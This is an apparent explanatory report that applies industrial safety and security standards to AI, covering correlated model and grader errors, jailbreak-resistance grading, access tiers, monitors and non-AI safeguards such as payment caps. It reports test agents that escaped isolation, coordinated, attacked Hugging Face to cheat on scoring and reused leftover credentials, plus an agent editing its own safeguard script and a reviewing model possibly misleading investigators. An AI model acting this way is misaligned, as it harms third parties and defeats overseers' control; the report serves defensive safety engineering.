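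### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Copies of one AI model share every flaw from training, much like two valves running the same program. A model that chooses its outputs partly by chance can give different answers to the same question, but this variation adds little independent information. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 answers from one small model to rough estimation questions were typically equivalent to 1.1 to 1.3 independent answers, compared with about 1.65 for 30 answers from different models.

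These figures come from a standard formula for the effective number of independent sources:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If n sources make errors with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent sources can't exceed 1/ρ, however large n becomes. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand models count as no more than two independent ones.

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and their developers use similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

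This can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In the 2026 study *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but on some of these the other models outvoted it.

Shared errors matter most for safety when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested whether a panel of graders avoids the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each picked the better of two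 answers 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have. By the formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders.

For rare failures, this correlation roughly equals β. A value of 0.56 is more than five times the worst figure in IEC's checklist, though the two come from very different kinds of system.

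Choosing graders from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images and found a lower correlation between families (0.53) than within them (0.67), but all 17 together were still equivalent to fewer than three independent models. Mixing strong and weak graders worked better by this measure, as adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone (91.5 per cent against 93.3), because the extra graders were often wrong.

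People's errors may be more independent of one another than AI models' errors are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), models from three companies forecast 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. However, the models were from an older generation, and some had probably seen the outcomes in their training data.

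Average correlation also can't show how often every model fails at once. Suppose three models each fail half the time, with no correlation between any two of them. All three might never fail together, or they might do so a quarter of the time, and the pairwise correlations would be the same in both cases. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, ran 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 that every model got wrong, or 5.2 per cent. A calculation from the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.1 per cent. Seventeen cases are few, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a universal failure. But a regulator who relied on pairwise figures could underestimate how often all the models fail together, which is the event that matters most.

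### One failure or 700?

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on practice tasks to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack it. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored so they could cheat. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

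The agents' failures had several causes in common. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 22 per cent of the tasks, and those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The messages then drew in more agents, so an engineer would call this a cascading failure as well as a common-cause one. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in.

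If we count each agent separately, 700 of the 1,200 failed, or 58 per cent. Of all the agents launched, a few per cent at most failed. If we count attacks, there was one failure. Attacks are the right unit for estimating how often something similar will happen, because the agents' decisions were not independent. The estimate is very uncertain, though, since a single event is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times it.

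The number of agents does matter for judging severity. METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The harm from 700 cooperating agents could therefore be far more than 700 times the harm from one, and a per-agent failure rate would not reflect this.

The investigation also had a common-cause problem. METR had far too many records to read by hand, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to review them. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled METR.

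### The same harm in fewer, larger events

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each do a job in which a failure injures one person, and each copy fails on 1 day in 1,000. The table compares copies that fail independently with copies that share some or all of their failures.

| Share of failures common to all copies | Expected injuries per day | Days with no injuries | All 1,000 copies fail on the same day |
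|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 37 per cent | practically never |
| 10 per cent | 1 | 41 per cent | once in 27 years |
| All | 1 | 99.9 per cent | once in 2.7 years |

The expected number of injuries and the risk to each person are the same in every row. Only a measure of societal risk, such as an F-N curve, would distinguish the rows.

Shared failures can also make a dangerous system look safe in a trial. If the copies share all their failures, a 100-day trial has about a 90 per cent chance of passing without an injury. The developer could then claim 100,000 failure-free days, one for each copy on each day. By the rule of three, that would put the failure rate below 3 in 100,000 per copy per day, when the true rate is 1 in 1,000. But the trial contains only 100 independent observations, one for each day, and they support an upper limit of 3 in 100.

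### Repairing every copy at once

The advantage of a shared flaw is that a developer who finds it can remove it from every copy. If the 1,000 copies fail independently and nobody can prevent the failures, as with worn springs, they cause about 3,650 injuries in ten years. If they share a single flaw and the developer repairs it after it first appears, the expected total is about 970. A company that runs its own AI service can replace the model centrally, whereas a maker of faulty valves would have to find and visit every plant.

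OpenAI did something similar after the attack. It reported that it had shut down all work on the model's family by 23 July, though it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. In preliminary experiments, it found that the instructions and software it provides to customers cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. The company can apply such a change to every copy on the day it makes it.

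But the repair has to come soon enough. A security alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to the agents' messages, but the staff decided not to stop the test. On 5 and 6 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the company closed the routes they were using. The agents found a new way to exchange messages on 8 July. OpenAI had fixed particular weaknesses in its network, but the models were still inclined to look for others. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

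Some effects also outlast the model that caused them. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained control of part of OpenAI's systems using credentials the earlier agents had left behind. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't withdraw the copies other people hold.

Every repair changes all the copies, so a bad one spreads as fast as a good one. A developer can limit this danger by updating a few copies first. If an update with a shared flaw goes to 10 of the 1,000 copies, its first failure injures 10 people instead of 1,000.

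Even a perfect repair comes after the first failure. In the example, about 1,000 people are injured on one day before the developer knows about the flaw. If a flaw could cause a much larger disaster, repairing it afterwards may help very little.

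## Can protection against deliberate misuse be graded by the attacker's strength?

The calculations so far assume that failures occur by chance. The pressure in the vessel rises for reasons unrelated to the valve's weaknesses, so an inspector can sample demands and count the failures. An attacker instead finds a weakness first and then creates a demand that exploits it.

Suppose a model explains how to make a nerve agent in reply to only one in a million phrasings of the question. For ordinary users, who rarely try more than a few phrasings, that is a failure rate ten times lower than the strict end of SIL 4. But an attacker could write a program that sends a million different phrasings, which has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. The attacker can then reuse the successful phrasing or post it online, and the failure rate for anyone who uses it is close to 100 per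 cent.

A program's probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that make it fail. This still holds under deliberate misuse, but the attacker chooses the inputs, so their probabilities no longer match those in normal use. Random testing can't estimate them because it samples what people usually ask. Security engineers therefore grade protection by the strength of the attacker it can withstand.

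### Four levels for industrial plants

The IEC 62443 series of standards for industrial control system security has four security levels. ISAGCA's industry overview, *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, gives the criteria for them.

| Security level | Violation it protects against | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
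| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

At the pressure vessel, level 1 might stop a contractor from changing the pressure limit by accident, and level 2 might stop a bored teenager with a downloaded hacking tool. Level 3 would have to stop criminals who understand the plant's controllers, and level 4 would have to stop a well-funded team determined to damage the plant.

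The standard distinguishes three uses of the scale. The target level is what the owner needs, based on a risk assessment. The capability level is what a product can provide when properly installed and configured, and the achieved level is what the finished plant has. If the owner sets a target of 3 and buys a controller capable of 3, but a technician leaves the factory password in place, the achieved level will be much lower. Buyers of a "SIL 2 valve" can likewise mistake the valve's capability for the level the installed system achieves.

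IEC (2013) lets a system meet its target despite a weak component if engineers add and document a compensating countermeasure elsewhere, such as a locked cabinet around an old controller that can't check passwords.

A single number can also leave out a lot of detail. According to IEC, the level of a zone, meaning a group of equipment with similar security needs, is more precisely a list of seven levels. They cover matters such as identifying users, keeping data confidential and responding to events in time. A zone might have (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3), with a 1 for confidentiality because nobody would gain much by reading its data.

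Although the levels describe attackers, a plant reaches a level by meeting a list of requirements, not by surviving an attack. This works if the listed measures stop the attackers described. Control engineers have had decades to learn which measures stop which intruders, but AI developers have no comparable list of measures that keep a model refusing harmful requests.

### Scoring an attack instead of a defence

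Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smartcards, relies more on trying to break the product. Evaluators look for weaknesses and estimate the effort an attacker would need to exploit them, called the attack potential. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* lists five factors: the time the attack takes, the attacker's expertise, the attacker's knowledge of the product, the opportunity to access it, and the equipment. Evaluators combine the scores for each factor, so an attack that takes two experts a month rates higher than one that takes an amateur an afternoon.

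The grade then depends on the strongest attack the product resists. The top two grades of vulnerability analysis have identical descriptions except for the attack potential, according to CSEC's *Scheme note 11* (2013), a notice from the Swedish certification body. The highest grade was also hard to use because the general evaluation manual of the time contained no method for it, so the Swedish body had to provide its own guidelines.

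Each technology also needs its own version of the scoring. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, adds access to sample devices as a factor, because an attacker may destroy several while learning to open one. For an AI model, the equivalent factors might be how many accounts an attacker needs and whether the company would notice the attempts.

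### RAND's five levels for model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. RAND (2024) proposed five security levels for protecting weights, each defined by the attackers it is likely to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
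| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or choose no particular target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organisations and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND then generally assigned the defence against each method to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use that method. SL2, for example, requires companies to keep weights only on servers, not on staff laptops. SL3 adds software that lets authorised staff use the weights without being able to copy them easily, and SL4 adds hardware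 that limits how fast data can leave the storage system.

These ratings are expert opinion, and the experts agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones. National security specialists told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states, so known attacks make the top attackers look weaker than they are. RAND also warns against grading an attack by its cost, because a state can reuse a hacking tool for much less than it cost to develop.

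The top level, SL5, is still mostly an aspiration. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of the requirements, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) say only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" the strongest operations. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading AI companies falls short of SL5.

RAND has since applied the method to algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. These are harder to protect because employees remember them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ask what an organisation would need to protect a particular secret from an attacker of a particular strength. They leave the organisation to decide whether that protection is worth its cost, and suggest that a company might reasonably choose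 SL4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Their approach separates measuring protection from judging how much is enough, as IEC 62443 does with its capability and target levels.

However, RAND's 2024 scheme doesn't cover people who misuse a model through its normal interface. A company could protect its model's weights from theft and still let anyone with a free account send the model messages.

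### How long does a jailbreak take?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model ignore its restrictions. A single rude answer does little harm, so testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. Xander Davies, who leads the team that looks for them at the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the team had found one in every leading system it had tested.

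The institute's measure resembles attack potential. It is the time and effort an expert spends finding an attack that gets past a system's safeguards and reliably produces the forbidden answers, about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards would. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, and Davies's talk give these figures.

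| Systems compared | Expert effort to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes for the earlier, over 7 hours for the later |
| Biological misuse against other harmful content | 5 hours against 10 minutes |
| Models with published weights against closed ones | About 15 times easier |

Only part of the 40-fold difference in the first row came from the later model's own resistance to misuse. Companies had also added more layers of protection, such as separate programs that monitor conversations as they happen, and had worked harder to find and close universal jailbreaks. The expert broke the earlier system with an already public flaw but had to develop a new attack for the later one.

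The two systems are anonymous, so the gap between them may partly reflect differences between companies. Each attack time also comes from one expert team's search, which a lucky guess could have shortened a good deal. The institute expects a beginner would take far longer to develop the second attack, and says its measure doesn't show whether a beginner could use the systems' answers.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that Davies's team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies cited for content outside biology, but the two tests may not have used the same standard of success.

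In a public competition held with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute counted 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. This shows that weaknesses were common, but grading a system by the strength of attacker it can resist would also require a record of how long each vulnerability took to find and how much the finder knew.

In the competition, a model's ability was also a weak predictor of its resistance to attack. The institute compared models' scores on a test of advanced science questions with the average success rate of the attacks, and differences in score accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. A developer therefore can't assume that a new model will be at least as secure as the one it replaces.

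### A four-step scale for jailbreaks

A scale for protection against AI misuse could take its attacker categories from IEC 62443 and RAND, and its evidence requirements from Common Criteria. This draft scale has four levels.

| Step | Attacker | What the system must withstand | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual user | An hour of rephrasing, with no special knowledge | Samples of real use, and trials by testers without training |
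| 2 | Determined amateur | A week with published jailbreaks and freely available AI tools | Repeated trials of all known jailbreaks and automated attacks on the current version |
| 3 | Skilled professional or criminal group | On average, at least 100 hours of expert work, using many accounts | Independent experts who know how the safeguards work can't find a universal jailbreak, or the company stops them before they can use it |
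| 4 | State-backed team | Months of work, help from insiders, and attempts to steal the weights | The evidence for step 3 with full access to the design, plus RAND's SL4 or SL5 for the weights |

Random testing is useful only at step 1, where people are not really searching for jailbreaks. For step 3, the evaluator could use a version of the rule of three. If experts find jailbreaks at a steady average rate, 300 hours of searching without finding one would support a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that finding one takes at least 100 hours on average. Eight experts could work those hours in a week. But experts who have learned the same methods will overlook the same weaknesses, so an evaluator would do better to hire people from different backgrounds than to add hours from one team.

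By these criteria, the system that an expert broke in 10 minutes with a published flaw fails step 2. The later system might pass step 2 for biological misuse, but the seven hours it took to break is far short of step 3. Its protection in other subjects could be much weaker. The UK AI Security Institute found that models sometimes answered malicious requests without any jailbreak, which would fail step 1.

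So each system needs several grades, like the seven levels assigned to a zone in a plant. A company might claim step 2 for biological weapons and step 1 for hacking. The target for each subject would depend on the harm the model could help cause. A model that can't provide useful information about pathogens needs little protection against questions about them. Some developers already tie safeguards to what a model can do.

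Step 4 is the hardest to support. Few testers outside a government could imitate a state's intelligence service, and a state that found a jailbreak would have good reason to keep it secret. A developer could at most show that it had taken the recommended measures and that strong teams had failed. The SL5 draft makes this kind of claim.

### When an amateur gets an expert's tools

One published jailbreak can remove all these distinctions. An expert may need a week to find it, but then anyone who can copy and paste can use it. The 10-minute result is an example, since somebody else had already done the difficult part. A system's grade could fall from step 3 to below step 2 in an afternoon without any change to the system. Lock makers have a milder version of this problem, because a burglar who reads how to open a lock still needs tools and practice.

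AI can also make weak attackers stronger without anybody publishing a jailbreak. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's work on securing model weights, expects AI models to give attackers with few resources more and more power. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can do an expert's work, the number of expert hours an attack takes becomes a less useful measure of protection, and a scale that describes attackers by their own skill would gradually come to overstate how well a system is protected.

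The scale can allow for this by describing what the attacker can do with the tools available on the day of the test. Step 2 then covers an amateur with this year's AI models, so a system that passed last year might fail now. This is inconvenient for developers, but it reflects the actual danger. It also means they should run automated attacks on their own systems before anyone else does.

Every grade would need an expiry date for the same reason. IEC 62443 already requires manufacturers to update their threat analysis periodically. For AI, a grade might last six months, and end sooner if the developer changed the model or its filters, or if somebody published a working jailbreak. In 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that AI models could complete half the time was doubling at least every eight months. At that pace, an attacker's tools would handle tasks four times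 as long after 16 months, so a certificate valid for several years would be worth little by the end.

### Access tiers, monitoring and repair

Developers can compensate for a model's weak refusals with protections elsewhere in the system, much as engineers lock the cabinet around an old controller. One way is to sort users into access tiers. Anonymous users might get the strictest filters, verified hospital laboratories might get fuller answers about pathogens, and a few vetted researchers might use the model with some filters off.

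Tiers help because harmful and legitimate requests often look alike. A security engineer checking a company's network asks many of the same questions as an attacker. According to the UK AI Security Institute, misuse may be easier to defend against without blocking useful work in areas with few legitimate uses. In other areas, a developer can strictly limit what unknown users can get if the people who need the answers have another way to get them.

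But each tier needs its own grade. The institute warns that looser access, such as permission to retrain the model or use it without some safeguards, can create weaknesses that are hard to fix. An attacker who can't break the public version may try to steal a vetted researcher's password or get a job at the researcher's laboratory. The top tier may therefore need to withstand stronger attackers than the public one, even though far fewer people use it.

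Tiers also make monitoring more effective. Suppose a monitor flags one in 1,000 of an attacker's attempts, and the company closes the account at the first flag. An attack that takes 10,000 attempts would use up about ten accounts. Attackers can easily get that many if accounts are free and anonymous, but it is much harder if each one requires a passport and an employer's signature.

Suppose the monitor also wrongly flags one innocent message in 100,000. On the imaginary service with 12 billion messages a week, that produces 120,000 false alarms a week, too many for staff to investigate properly. A tier of 5,000 vetted users who each send 100 messages a week would produce five. The same monitor can therefore support a much stronger claim about a small tier than about the public service.

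Rapid repair limits the value of a jailbreak. If a jailbreak takes an expert seven hours to find and works for 30 days, the attacker spends 14 minutes of work per day of access. If the company fixes it after one day, the attacker spends seven hours for that day. Davies's team helps by reporting its findings to the companies so they can make repairs. An evaluator could measure repair speed by reporting a new jailbreak and timing how long it kept working. But rapid repair does not stop an attacker who needs only one answer, such as a recipe for a poison.

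### Models that anyone can download

None of these measures works once a developer has published a model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute explains that users can cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, switch off any separate filters, and keep their copy when the developer releases a corrected one. The developer also can't block them by closing an account, because they don't need one to run the model. Developers may be able to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The institute cites early evidence that this can work, though it is unclear how precise the method is.

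An open model's refusals probably pass step 1 of the four-step scale and fail step 2, because a technique for removing them has been published. It would therefore make sense to grade an open model on what it can do with its safeguards removed. If those capabilities are harmless, the model needs no protection, but if they would be dangerous in an amateur's hands, no later safeguard will change that.

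Open models also limit the value of a closed model's grade. According to outside data in the institute's report, the best open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model resists attackers well but an open model can do the same things half a year later, attackers can wait and use the open model. The institute calls this interval an adaptation buffer, in which governments and companies can prepare, for example by repairing software that the model would help to attack. Regulators would have to decide how to use the time that strong protection of closed models provides.

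### One specification for accidents and attacks

Under IEC 61508, engineers should analyse security threats if malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, but the standard refers them to others, chiefly IEC 62443, for the method. The vessel's shut-off function needs both standards, because its SIL 3 calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. An intruder who changes the limit from 2.6 bar to 26 bar makes the function fail on every demand, however reliable the valve. ISAGCA lists a 2017 attack in which malware called Triton targeted the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant.

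SIL 3 specifies a failure rate, whereas security level 3 describes the kind of attacker a system should withstand. Nobody can multiply the two together without knowing how often somebody will attack, and that may depend on how attractive and how poorly defended the plant looks. At a plant, a valve that never sticks doesn't make up for a control computer with no password.

A combined scheme for AI would therefore require a system to meet two standards for each job. For the agent on the night shift, the first might be to keep the rate at which it ignores the pressure limit below one in 10,000 ordinary situations, and the second might be to withstand a step-3 attacker who hides instructions in a supplier's email. Inspectors could test the first with samples from the plant's normal work. Testing the second would require experts to try to take control of the agent, and the result would have an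 expiry date.

The two requirements can also conflict. IEC 62443 does not let security measures obstruct essential functions unless a risk assessment supports it. For example, neither access controls nor a firewall that has sealed off part of the network may stop the shut-off valve from working. An AI filter could break this rule by blocking every message about toxic gases, including the agent's warning to the duty engineer of a leak. Inspectors would have to test the filter on genuine leak reports as well as on attacks.

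## Should the target apply to the model or to the safeguards around it?

The computer that runs a chemical plant from minute to minute usually has no integrity level. Engineers assume that it will fail fairly often and give the integrity level to something separate and simpler, such as a pressure vessel's shut-off function. The owner of an AI system could likewise assume that the model sometimes misbehaves and put limits around it that it can't change, instead of trying to prove that it almost never misbehaves.

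IEC 61508 already divides a plant this way. According to Carrone, engineers assess the hazards of the equipment together with its control system, and only then decide what protection to add. The standard recommends keeping that protection separate from the control system. Engineers may build safety functions into the control system, but they must then ensure that a failure in a less critical function can't affect a more critical one.

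### How far engineers trust an ordinary controller

Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To…* summarises the conditions that clause 7.5.2.4 of IEC 61508-1 sets for owners who don't want to treat the controller as a safety system. The owner can't claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, and has to demonstrate whatever rate the analysis assumes. The owner must also identify every foreseeable way the controller could fail dangerously, and keep the controller separate from the safety system.

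The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the version of the standard for the process industries, goes further and limits how much risk reduction an analyst can credit to a controller in a layers of protection analysis.

| Situation | Clause | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's failure starts the accident | 8.2.2 | Analysts may not assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour |
| The controller acts as a layer of protection | 9.3.2 | It may count for a risk reduction of at most 10 |
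| The controller appears more than once in one accident sequence | 9.3.4 | One layer if its own failure started the accident, two if something else did |

The first edition, IEC (2003), required the risk reduction to be below 10, so the newer text is very slightly looser. Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and sits on the American committee for the standard, says on the Kenexis podcast that most analysts had used a factor of 10 since the early 1990s.

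In another episode of the Kenexis podcast, Marszal calls the limit on the failure rate pessimistic, because at that rate a small plant with 100 control loops would have about ten dangerous failures a year. He still defends it, partly because staff can change an ordinary control loop, or leave it in manual mode, without the formal review that a safety system requires.

Marszal illustrates the rule on repeated use with an industrial heater, in which liquid flows through tubes above a flame. If the flow stops, the tubes can melt and burst. The controller regulates the flow, and can also sound an alarm when the tubes get hot and turn the flame down when the flow drops. If the controller's own failure stopped the flow, the analyst may count the alarm or the lower flame, but not both. If a pump outside the controller's reach failed, the analyst may count both. Marszal's calculations show that two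 layers that share only the controller's processor can together reduce the risk by a factor of 100, but not 1,000.

A standby copy of the controller also does not count as independent, because it shares firmware and other components with the main unit and takes over only if the system detects that the main unit has failed.

### The model as an ordinary controller

These rules transfer to AI quite directly. An owner could count a model's alignment as a layer of protection that reduces risk by a factor of 10 at most. If the model started the trouble, the owner could give its alignment no credit, since an agent that has decided to make an improper payment can't also be the safeguard against that payment. Having a second copy of the model review the first would be much like relying on the standby controller.

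The rest of the risk reduction would come from ordinary engineering. The owner can restrict the agent's permissions, cap its spending, and fit a shut-off that works without the agent's cooperation. IEC requires a manual means of shutdown independent of the safety computer, unless the specification says otherwise. A safety system that shuts down the process must also normally keep it down until someone performs a reset.

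Separation has to cover access as well as equipment. Under a note in the 2003 edition, neither a failure of the non-safety functions nor programming access to their software may be able to cause a dangerous failure of the safety function. The deployment safeguard that OpenAI's Astra rewrote would not have met this condition, because the agent could edit the script that enforced it.

### A payment agent and its cap

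Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, who send about 10,000 invoices a year. The directors decide that a wrong payment of more than £100,000 should happen at most once in 1,000 years. The bank's software is set to reject any payment by the agent above that amount, and the directors need to work out how reliable this cap has to be.

Large wrong payments could start in two ways. A fraudster might send a false invoice for more than £100,000, which the company expects once every two years. Here the agent is a layer of protection, because it should recognise the fraud. With a credit of 10, it pays one such invoice in ten, or 0.05 a year. The agent might also start a huge payment itself, perhaps by losing a decimal point or because its training gave it some aim the company doesn't share. For this the company assumes 0.1 a year, the rounded figure that process engineers use for a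 controller. The cap therefore faces 0.15 demands a year:

0.001 / 0.15 ≈ 0.0067

It may fail about once in 150 demands, which is SIL 2. The result depends on how far the company trusts the agent.

| Assumption about the agent | Demands on the cap per year | Permitted failures of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| It pays every false invoice and makes its own large error once in 10 years | 0.6 | 1 in 600 |
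| It pays one false invoice in 10 and makes its own large error once in 10 years | 0.15 | 1 in 150 |
| It pays one false invoice in 1,000 and makes its own large error once in 1,000 years | 0.0015 | 2 in 3 |

Either cautious assumption leads to SIL 2. The optimistic one makes the cap almost unnecessary, even though only the company's opinion of the agent has changed. The limit on credit exists to prevent this.

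A fixed cap can plausibly meet the requirement. It has few ways to fail apart from somebody switching it off or changing the number. If that happens by mistake once in ten years, and staff send a dummy payment of £100,001 every month to check, the cap will not be working about 0.4 per cent of the time, which is within the limit of 0.67 per cent. Checking every three months would raise that to about 1.25 per cent, which is over the limit.

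The cap would fail the requirement if a member of staff could release blocked payments at the agent's request. HSE usually assumes that an operator responds wrongly one time in ten. At that rate, 0.015 wrong payments a year would get through, which is 15 times the target. Payments above the cap should instead go through staff who work from the contract and never see the agent's recommendation.

The weakest number is the 0.1 a year for the agent's own errors. IEC 61508 allows an owner to assume that rate only with evidence, and for this agent it equals one large error in 100,000 invoices. By the rule of three, showing that would take 300,000 test invoices with no large errors. If the company had tested only 3,000, it couldn't rule out ten large errors a year. The cap would then be needed almost every month, so a monthly check would often come too late to find it disabled. To meet the target,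 somebody could disable the cap by mistake no more than about once in 1,000 years.

The cap also doesn't stop the agent from making 50 wrong payments of £99,000, so the company needs a daily total too. Neither limit stops small errors. Three thousand error-free tests would still be consistent with ten wrong payments a year, which would cost £20,000 at an average of £2,000 each. The company has to accept that loss or find a more accurate agent.

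The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 makes engineers reconsider the design when instruments alone must reduce a risk by a factor of 10,000 or more. According to Kenexis' *When all you eggs are BPCS and SIS protection layers*, they first have to look for a safer process or for protection that doesn't rely on instruments, and they must also reconsider common-cause failures among the instruments. The equivalent for the payment agent would be a separate account with no overdraft that never holds more than £100,000. Even if every software check failed, the agent couldn't spend more than the account held.

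### The supervision function in TR 5469

The technical report on AI and functional safety that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted similarly favors a design that tolerates the AI's failures over one that relies only on improving the AI. One option is a supervision function, sometimes called a safety cage, that keeps the AI's output within limits set without AI. The spending cap is a very simple example.

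A simple limit can be so narrow that the AI can do only what the limiter would have done, in which case the owner gains nothing from having the AI. If a company set the payment cap at £50, its agent would be safe, but the finance department would still pay nearly every invoice by hand.

Fixed limits also work badly where the system responds slowly. Suppose the pressure in the vessel must never pass 2.6 bar, it can rise by 0.1 bar a second, and the valve takes two seconds to close. A guard then has to act by 2.4 bar. Control engineers calculate such margins with barrier functions, which mark out a region that the system can't leave as long as the controls stay within set limits. An AI controller can act freely while the system is well inside the region, and a conventional controller takes over near the edge. TR 5469 warns that the calculated regions are typically conservative.

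The same report describes monitors that watch for trouble and switch to a backup. Some compare each input with the training data, but simple limits on inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in that data when the inputs are complicated. Others check the AI's output against a known boundary or use the network's own confidence, though classifiers often give wrong answers confidently. Developers may build the monitor with machine learning if they can justify how independent it is from the main system. One of the report's examples is a smaller network trained on labelled data and the main network's outputs. This network could easily learn the main network's mistakes wherever the labels didn't correct them.

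### A gatekeeper that demands proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a much more ambitious guard. It has a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification in that world model. A gatekeeper built on this idea would allow an action only if it came with a proof, and would otherwise leave control to a simpler backup. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop such a gatekeeper.

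The working products are much narrower. Cedar, Amazon's language for writing access rules, is one of the closest. Its developers use a mathematical model of the program that applies the rules. They have proved that the model has certain properties, such as that a prohibition always overrides a permission, and they test the real program against it. In December 2025 Amazon announced a service that checks an AI agent's actions against Cedar rules before they take effect. A company could write its £100,000 cap as such a rule.

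The proofs make it very unlikely that the program will misapply the cap, but they don't show that £100,000 is the right limit or that a £90,000 invoice is genuine. A full gatekeeper is meant to cover such questions through its world model, which would need to describe suppliers, fraudsters and the company's own staff, and the proof would be only as good as that description. Engineers can model gas in a steel vessel accurately enough for this, but nobody has a comparably accurate model of how people respond to an email.

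### Unsafe states and safe states

A guard has to recognise danger and have a safe action to take. IEC requires the specification to define a safe state for every safety function. The vessel's safe state is a closed feed line, and the payment agent's is an unpaid invoice. Carrone gives the example of a lift, where a ratchet stops the car from falling if the cable breaks.

The specification also has to identify states that are safe individually but create a hazard when they coincide, as when too many vessels vent gas into the same flare. Pausing one hospital's scheduling agent might be harmless because staff can take over for a day, but pausing the same agent in every hospital in a country might not be. The ability to switch off all copies at once therefore needs its own hazard analysis.

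For a function that works continuously, the safety system also has to detect a fault and respond before the accident can happen. A person with a shut-off button often can't do this for an agent that acts in seconds. Even with more time, the person has to decide to press the button. OpenAI's staff had an alert about their agents' messages two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue.

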